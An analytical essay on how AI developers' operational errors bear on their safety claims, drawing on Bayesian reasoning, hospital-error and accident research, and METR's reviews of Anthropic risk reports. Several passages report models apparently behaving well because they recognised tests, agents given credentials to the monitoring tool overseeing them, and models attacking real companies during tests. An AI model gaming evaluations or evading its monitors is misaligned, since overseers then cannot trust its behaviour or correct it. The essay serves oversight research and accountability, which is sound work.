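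The procedure also gives a great deal of power to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve model releases, decides how to interpret the policy and can receive complaints that a release broke it. An employee who thought Mythos Preview had gone to partners too early could complain to another executive, but the officer would still decide what "publicly deploy" means. An outside reviewer could examine that question independently, as Anthropic has promised to commission a review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year.

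## How much an error should count against a safety claim

Someone who trusts an AI developer usually accepts three claims: that the organisation means well, that it can carry out its plans, and that a particular model poses little risk. An error can count heavily against one of these claims but very little against the others.

Operational errors such as the flipped sign of 2019 are weak evidence about an organisation's intentions, because it did not intend the result. How an organisation responds to a warning is stronger evidence. OpenAI launched the over-agreeable GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, which suggests that the company gave users' approval a great deal of weight.

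Nearly all the cases are some evidence against the claim that the organisation can carry out its plans. Redwood Research drew this conclusion from Anthropic's repeated grading of its models' reasoning, though it praised the company for reporting it.

An error counts against a claim that a model is low-risk if it affects something the argument for that claim relied on. The leak of Claude Code's source did not change how Claude behaves. Grading Mythos Preview's reasoning does count, because Anthropic's case for the model's safety relied partly on that reasoning.

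It is easy to confuse a company's competence with its intentions. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI cite its models' sycophancy, which OpenAI describes as a training mistake, as evidence that the company set out to manipulate people. A company's admirers can make the opposite mistake and take its sincere worry about AI as evidence that it has configured its servers correctly.

### Disclosed and discovered errors

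Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. Suppose an outsider wonders whether an organisation is reliable and then learns of an error. In its odds form, the rule is

odds of "unreliable" afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | unreliable) / P(evidence | reliable)

Here P(evidence | unreliable) is the probability of seeing this evidence if the organisation is unreliable. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the fraction equals 1 and the outsider has no reason to change their mind.

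How much an error should count against a safety claim depends heavily on how the error comes to light, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Over a given period, a reliable organisation has a 0.3 probability of making a serious error and discloses 90% of its errors, while an unreliable one has a 0.8 probability and discloses 30%. An outsider initially considers an organisation equally likely to be either kind.

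| What the outsider learns | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Ratio | Chance of "unreliable" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation disclosed an error | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.9 | 47% |
| It disclosed no error | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 51% |
| It made an error that outsiders would have found anyway | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 73% |
| It made two such errors, independently | 0.09 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 88% |
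| It hid an error that outsiders later found | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 19 | 95% |

A self-disclosed error barely helps to distinguish a reliable organisation from an unreliable one. It even slightly favours "reliable", because the unreliable organisation hides most of its errors. Silence is just as uninformative. An error that would have come out anyway is much better evidence, because whether people hear of it doesn't depend on the organisation's honesty. The last row assumes that outsiders are equally likely to uncover a hidden error at either organisation.

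By this reasoning, Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026 count more against its reliability than their modest harm might suggest, because outsiders found both. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for disclosing that their graders were reading their models' reasoning, since no outsider could have seen this. The Hugging Face break-in is a mixed case. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role for long. It had more choice about revealing that its staff had seen warnings in May and June.

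Credit for disclosing an error applies only when judging the organisation. If a grader saw a model's reasoning, that reasoning is less reliable evidence of the model's motives, regardless of who reported the mistake.

This simplified example assumes only two kinds of organisation, and its results depend on the numbers chosen. If the unreliable organisation disclosed 60% of its errors instead of 30%, a disclosed error would favour "unreliable" by about 1.8 to 1. Disclosure rates may also change with how people react. Honest organisations will admit less if observers punish every admission, but rewarding every admission gives unreliable organisations a reason to publish a few small mistakes to look candid.

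The example also treats all errors as equally serious. A careful organisation might well finish an evaluation three days late, but it would rarely leave biological filters off for eleven months. If reliable organisations make an error of that size with probability 0.02 and unreliable ones with probability 0.2, discovering one multiplies the odds that an organisation is unreliable by ten. The number of errors also depends on how much work an organisation does. Anthropic runs far more training and testing than METR, so it would make more errors even if it were equally careful.

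Multiplying the ratios for two errors is valid only if the errors are independent. One technical fault exposed the reasoning of three Claude models, and an observer should count it as one error, not three. Even separate errors may share a deeper cause, such as a rushed release schedule. An outsider who already knew about the rush should give the second error less weight than the table shows.

Finally, the table treats disclosure as all or nothing. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman can make only true statements, but he chooses which ones. To weigh these statements properly, a buyer has to ask what the salesman would have said if the box were empty. Postmortems raise the same problem, because the company that writes one chooses which facts to include. Even an honest account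 can be wrong about causes, as Anthropic's first diagnosis of its security-test incidents was.

### Edmondson's study of hospital errors

Good management can increase the number of errors an organisation records. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, found this in a 1996 study of hospital drug errors. She had expected better-led nursing teams to have fewer errors, but they recorded more.

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's digest of her paper, describes a study of eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days.

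Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units, a response rate of 55%. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

Edmondson then compared how the units ranked on each survey measure with how they ranked on error rate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching, 0.74 with the quality of relationships in the unit, and 0.76 with staff ratings of the unit's performance.

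She concluded that the recorded rate depends on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that this willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. Several of her results fit this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how staff rated their unit. The outside observer's ranking of openness closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Severity of illness did not explain the pattern, which became slightly stronger after adjusting for it.

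The study is small, though, and not all of its results are clear. Two survey measures that dealt more directly with reporting had correlations of 0.55 and 0.44 with the error rate, but neither was statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that nobody knew how many errors the units had actually made. The open units may have made fewer errors than the rest and reported nearly all of them, or they may have made just as many. Her data show only that the recorded rate is an unreliable measure of care.

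Hospital units differed sharply in how they treated mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the stricter units who recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" after a mistake. Edmondson told the magazine that the treatment of mistakes depended on small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and their particular doctors and nurse managers, rather than on the culture of the whole hospital. If AI companies are similar, a candid postmortem from one team is weak evidence of whether another team at the same company reports its mistakes.

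Other researchers have used error reports in the opposite way. When Vogus and Sutcliffe tested a survey of safety culture on 1,685 nurses in 125 units, they treated fewer reported medication errors and patient falls as evidence of greater safety. That makes sense if staff report nearly everything, but a unit whose staff are afraid to report errors can also look safe.

Openness is not enough by itself either. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study of whether head nurses in 54 Belgian nursing teams acted in line with what they told their staff about safety. The study's lead researcher, Hannes Leroy, said that a safe climate needs both respect for existing safety rules and constructive responses to errors. A company that forgives mistakes but does not insist on its own rules would meet only the second condition.

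Edmondson's finding is a reason not to rank AI organisations by how many errors they have published. METR published a long account of its stolen key, which makes it look more careless than an organisation that had a key stolen and never noticed. Anthropic would not have learned that its models had attacked real companies if it had not searched its old test runs, and a developer that had not searched would have had nothing to report.

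The comparison with hospitals is imperfect, however, because the nurses reported errors in confidence, while an AI company publishes its errors to customers, competitors and regulators. The company therefore has stronger reasons to withhold errors, but also some reasons to publish them that the nurses lacked, such as appearing honest before someone else discloses them.

### When the argument for low risk may be wrong

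Developers rely mostly on arguments to support the claim that a model is safe, because the disaster they want to rule out has never happened. An operational error can weaken such an argument even if the error itself does no harm.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

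P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attacks. It argues that an attack will get past all three only once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, perhaps because a single setting can disable more than one safeguard, and in that case an attack would succeed once in 1,000 attempts. The total is

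0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11 in a million

Ten of those 11 come from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the developer improved its safeguards until the official estimate was zero, the total would still be 10 in a million.

Anthropic's biological filters show how such a flaw can arise, because a single software flag had turned off both the filters and the related logging. If a case like this led a reviewer to raise the chance of an unsound argument from 1% to 5%, the total would rise to about 51 in a million. An error in one area can therefore make a claim about another less believable.

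Ord and colleagues supported the 1% chance of a serious flaw with plenty of evidence that careful people make mistakes at about that rate or more often. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1–2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. A statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as papers in the best journals, and a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted.

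They also describe the safety report for RHIC, a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Before it started running, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The report relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or the visible stars. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them even if such disasters were common. The researchers' corrected argument gave an even lower estimate of the risk. The flaw had made the report less trustworthy, but it did not make the collider dangerous.

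Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than the estimate, but they argue that an estimate of one in a million could hardly fall but could rise a great deal. They also consider whether their own argument might be flawed. In their main example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion and they revise it to about one in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that they are wrong should still settle on about one in ten million, which is 100 times the report's figure.

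Their reasoning matters most when a developer claims that a risk is tiny. If the developer's argument puts the chance of disaster at 5%, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed makes little difference. Even if the risk would be 20% in that case, the total rises only to 5.15%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities of disaster people put forward for AI are "very far from tiny". That is true of many forecasts about AI as a whole, but developers make much more reassuring claims about individual models. Anthropic has called the risk from some of its models "very low" without giving a number, and the lower the risk implied by such a phrase, the more the claim depends on the argument being sound.

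A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in a small part of one, about whether a model could help with cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events. If an error lowered confidence in just one component to 90%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 86%.

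Barrett and colleagues caution that this applies to arguments in which every part is necessary and the parts are independent. An argument can be much stronger if separate lines of reasoning support the same conclusion. In the example of the three safeguards and the faulty setting, suppose the developer had a second argument for the one-in-a-million figure, also with a 1% chance of being unsound, and that the two could fail only through separate mistakes. Both would then be unsound in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total would fall from 11 to about 1.1 in a million.

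Physicists later made a case of this kind for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued that any microscopic black holes it produced would decay almost at once. If they did not decay, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and only uncharged ones could be dangerous. If they did lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

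Independent arguments are harder to find for an AI model. A developer may cite both the model's good behaviour in tests and the absence of bad intentions in its chain of thought. A model that recognises a test could undermine both by behaving well and writing nothing suspicious. Outside challengers can help find such shared weaknesses, and Barrett and colleagues and Ord and colleagues both recommend appointing people whose job is to attack the argument. METR did roughly this when it questioned Anthropic about its 2025 risk report.

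### Perrow and the high-reliability theorists

Researchers who study industrial accidents have long asked whether good intentions should be expected to produce reliable work. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic answer after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He thought major accidents were likely in systems that are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. According to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by the American health research agency AHRQ, he believed that a major accident becomes almost inevitable in some such settings, whatever people do to improve safety.

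Perrow also argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complicated. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A loosely similar case occurred in July 2026, when the secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the security tool monitoring them. On Perrow's view, an accident at a well-meaning AI company would be unsurprising and would provide little evidence about its staff.

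The high-reliability theorists disagreed. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, and looked for what these had in common. Daniel Little's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their belief that organisations "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". It also lists five maxims from the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe: pay attention to weak signals, avoid extreme simplification, stay close to day-to-day operations, be able to recover from failures, and defer to expertise.

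OpenAI's record fits badly with several of these. Its managers overrode the expert testers who thought GPT-4o felt off. The message board that a team saw in May 2026 was a weak signal, and the staff who treated the July takeover mainly as an infrastructure fault were simplifying. Little describes a similar case at NASA, where managers dismissed a foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia because earlier strikes had done no serious harm. But such comparisons are easy to make afterwards. Most large organisations probably receive many weak signals that come to nothing, and these rarely appear in reports.

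Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both theories. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. He put manufacturing among the safer industries, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. They argue that the danger depends on how engineers design each system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft that give controllers time to correct a mistake.

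Their criticism of the high-reliability theorists matters more for AI. Choosing organisations with good records and listing their habits does not show that the habits caused the records. The organisations also had unusual advantages, since their technology changed slowly, they understood it almost completely, and safety was often the main purpose of their work. On a carrier in peacetime, the most junior sailor can call off a landing, partly because delaying a flight does little harm. Calling off a landing can also only make things safer, and the sailor needs no wider knowledge to do it.

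AI developers have none of these advantages. Their technology changes within months, they do not fully understand it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have products to sell. METR and the AI Security Institute are closer to the carrier because safety is their purpose, but they also made errors, so a safety mission is evidently not enough to prevent them. The sailor's veto is easier to copy, because stopping an evaluation delays it by a few days at most and is nearly always the safe choice. OpenAI's new rule that responders must pause on a serious alert is therefore sensible.

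Leveson and colleagues also insist that reliability and safety are different. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a normal electrical signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as a sign of landing, and it shut down the engines too early. AISI's test of Mythos 5 was similar in one respect, since the internet connection worked exactly as the institute intended. An organisation could carry out every plan perfectly and still cause harm because the plan was wrong.

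### How sincere organisations drift into failure

A third group of researchers explains how competent people can come to accept dangers they would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

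Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They list four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight. None of these requires bad motives. The people who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, likewise think investigators should generally assume that staff acted in good faith and did their best with the information they had.

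AISI's decision to keep giving its agents open internet access, which had seemed acceptable with earlier models, looks like a mild case of false reassurance. But Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters as their evidence, and they acknowledge that these show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. An organisation may drift for years without an accident, or notice and correct itself. If drift is common everywhere, finding it at one AI company is weak evidence that the company is worse than its rivals.

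The theory suggests that a warning staff explain away, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, should count more than a flipped sign. A flipped sign is usually a single slip that staff correct when they see the result, whereas staff can use the same explanation to dismiss the next warning.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, asked what a project to build artificial general intelligence would need for people to trust it. He wrote the document in November 2017 and named six requirements:

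- trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control understand the danger
- closure: the project can keep its discoveries secret
- operational security: outsiders cannot steal its code
- common good commitment: its leaders and staff credibly want a good outcome for everyone
- alignment mindset: somebody with real technical authority can foresee new ways for the AI to go wrong
- resources: the project is far enough ahead of less careful rivals to take its time

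Good intent is one requirement among six, and Yudkowsky considered it relatively easy to satisfy. He described several levels of performance for each requirement. In security, the token level is that "random people are not allowed to wander through the building", while at the adequate level a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the project's work unnoticed. Anthropic has said that some protections on that scale are probably beyond any company acting alone.

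According to Yudkowsky's document, an adequate alignment mindset requires a project to write down the assumptions its safety depends on and keep checking that they are true. Anthropic had written down that it tried to keep its models' reasoning away from the graders, but it did not check this well enough. Yudkowsky also warned that when a careful project joins a less careful one, the combined project has the weaker standard. Anthropic's standard fell in a similar way when it relied on outside vendors that screened its contractors poorly.

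However, the scheme is hard to use as a test. Much of it rests on Yudkowsky's personal judgement, and he wrote that a project's alignment mindset then essentially had to depend on trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares. A reader who disagrees with him about how difficult alignment is could reasonably set a different standard. The scheme is still useful as a reason not to infer competence from motives, because a project could score perfectly on intent and fail on the other five.

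### Arnold on careful development

Raymond Arnold (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, examines a plan that several AI companies have followed in some form. Under this plan, a company builds a weak AI, uses it to learn how to control a stronger one, and repeats, pausing whenever the next step looks too dangerous. Arnold thinks the plan assumes, though people seldom say so, that the company will actually use its safety methods every time and actually pause.

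He gives several reasons to doubt this. Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. Some security rules do nothing to improve security, which teaches engineers to distrust the useful ones. The signs that it is time to pause are subtle and unwelcome. A pause also leaves hundreds of people without clear work and worried about their jobs. Those who disagree with it can move to a less cautious company.

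Arnold compares AI companies with hospitals and biology laboratories. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious safety events, but only after about eight years of effort, and he is not sure he believes the figures. Someone who had worked in a biology laboratory told him that workers generally did as little for safety as they could get away with, and that leaders argued that their laboratory belonged in the least demanding safety category. Anthropic's repeated changes to its capability thresholds look a little like this, although the company gave technical reasons for them.

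His strongest claim is that company leaders must put reliable organisation among their top three priorities, and that ranking it only in their top seven will end in catastrophe. He draws this from a decade of trying to change the culture of organisations, and admits he may not be able to argue for it persuasively. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without ever having had to keep it, which broadly fits his argument. But OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in 2026, so a large company can pause at least briefly when its leaders see a reason.

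Some people doubt that the methods of high-reliability engineering can work for advanced AI at all. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that engineers can make a bridge or a sensor dependable because they know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters, and that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. The author still thinks something equally rigorous is necessary, because there will be no second attempt after the first time such systems have a chance to seize power.

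A commenter replied that engineers could at least make AI very reliable at much narrower tasks. The author answered that a car can work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain, so high reliability in tests may not carry over to new conditions.

Both have a point, but the operational errors of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the commenter's view. Anthropic knew that its test network should stay offline, and it knew exactly what its graders should read. Ordinary engineering can achieve a lot on tasks this well defined, so failing at them is harder to excuse than failing to predict how a new model will behave.

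## Ways to compare what organisations promise with what they do

An Anthropic employee with the right access could have checked whether the test network was offline or what the graders were reading. Most people deciding how far to trust an AI company don't have that access. They can score what the company publishes, rely on a reviewer who has seen more, or use laws that require the company to report its failures. Older industries have tried similar methods, with mixed results.

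### Scoring what companies publish

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and five others signed in July, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made content, publish safety information, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

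Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The eight commitments were worded too loosely to mark each one simply as kept or broken, so they divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

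The researchers then searched each company's own publications, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgements.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators) and Apple came last with 13% (four). The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on the three indicators for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored nothing.

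A score of 0 can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, so the 17% does not show that the companies guarded their weights badly. Some of them barely develop models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others may have withheld details of their defences for security reasons.

A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can earn the point for an insider-threat programme by describing one convincingly, whether or not anyone reads its alerts. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that every company was judged on the same kind of evidence and controlled its own score. This is fair to the companies, but the method therefore measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. It would have excluded the New York Times interviews about GPT-4o, Fortune's discovery of Anthropic's open file store and all of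 METR's reviews.

The evidence also ends on 31 December 2024, before any of the errors of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's first place therefore does not reflect how it handled the over-agreeable model four months later. Newer evidence might even have raised the scores of OpenAI and Anthropic, because a frank postmortem reports a model's limitations and risks, which earns points on several indicators.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, and say what they changed because of the commitment. This last suggestion is particularly useful because many signatories were probably testing their models for dangerous abilities before 2023, so a high score may reflect what they would have done anyway.

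### The AI Safety Index

A newer comparison relies more on expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index about twice a year. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven independent specialists in AI and governance graded nine companies in six areas for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic ranked first overall and led in five of the six areas. The industry as a whole did poorly, and AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that companies were failing to combat "existential" threats. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

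Experts can take account of conduct that a company would never advertise. For example, the 2026 panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A search of the company's own documents for evidence of kept promises would probably not have counted these against it. But a grade combines many things, and another seven experts might weigh them differently.

First place is also only relative. Anthropic got it after leaking its own source code, accidentally grading its models' reasoning several times and withdrawing its promise to pause, though the panel may have been right that the other eight companies were worse. The experts also could not mark a company down for errors it had not disclosed or not yet found. The July edition came out about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and before Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real companies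 and that its biological filters had been off for contractors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk documents

An outside reviewer with access to internal evidence can sometimes find such problems earlier. METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its models since October 2025, under terms that have varied considerably.

The earliest review covered Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received the drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge what the public was missing, and it got further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. METR found the redactions justified on balance and agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might not need to write out simpler thoughts, such as noticing a test, and that Anthropic's evaluations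 could miss this "instinctual" reasoning. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, again in unredacted form. METR (2026) also drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities, including the length of the software tasks it could complete. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was particularly worried that Opus 4.6 had behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

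METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding to release the model. A reviewer who assesses a model after launch may therefore agree that it is safe without showing that the company had good enough grounds to launch it.

METR was more critical of the first Risk Report under Anthropic's new scaling policy, published in February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Its own earlier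 research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence beyond what Anthropic provided, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. A headline reporting the agreement would be accurate but would leave out the more important finding, that Anthropic's argument was inadequate. Anthropic had just replaced a fixed rule with a promise to publish careful arguments about risk, and this was one of the first.

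METR published its review of the report it first received, alongside an updated review of the changes Anthropic planned to make, and recommended that readers use the original. This practice is useful because readers who see only a review of the corrected text cannot tell how good the company's work was before someone checked it.

Later reviews gave METR less control. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review of the August Risk Report's section on misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it before publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. For an assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. That assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but METR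 also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days.

METR stated these conditions openly, and nothing suggests that Anthropic used its powers to hide an awkward result. But a veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. Anthropic has also been widening access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as Anthropic's staff do.

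### The threshold for automated AI research

METR's most searching review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer determines whether the company has crossed its scaling policy's threshold for automated research. Crossing it triggers compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses the threshold when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than, say, more computing power.

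In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

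METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was somewhat misleading, though not false. Its best estimate was below two, but the policy sets the threshold at two, and readers could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was. A phrase such as "probably a little under two, and possibly over" would have revealed very little to competitors.

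METR also made its own estimate for October, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

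| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

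METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. If the rate of progress doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. Whether that meets the threshold is debatable, because the policy requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI but does not specify what percentage of it AI must account for.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic came close to agreeing when it wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The main reason for doubt is that, as METR noted, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, and comparing the present with a slow period makes the increase look larger. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate.

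None of this shows that Anthropic broke its policy, but outsiders cannot use the threshold to hold the company accountable if reasonable methods put the crucial number anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 and Anthropic chooses which estimate to believe. A better rule would require precautions once the company can no longer rule out a doubling, so that they would apply even when the estimates are uncertain.

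### The dispute over redactions

Readers cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving, details of what might slow the company down, and the company's forecasts. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The check would have been one of the most direct tests of whether a company that describes itself as safety-first spends its resources accordingly.

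METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. This is a stronger argument than an appeal to trade secrets alone, because faster progress at less careful companies could increase the risk METR was assessing.

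The same argument is less convincing when applied to a parliament. In late November a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked about the redactions, and on 4 December White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, so Anthropic could have shared the full report without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but thinks the US Congress should use its legal power to demand the rest.

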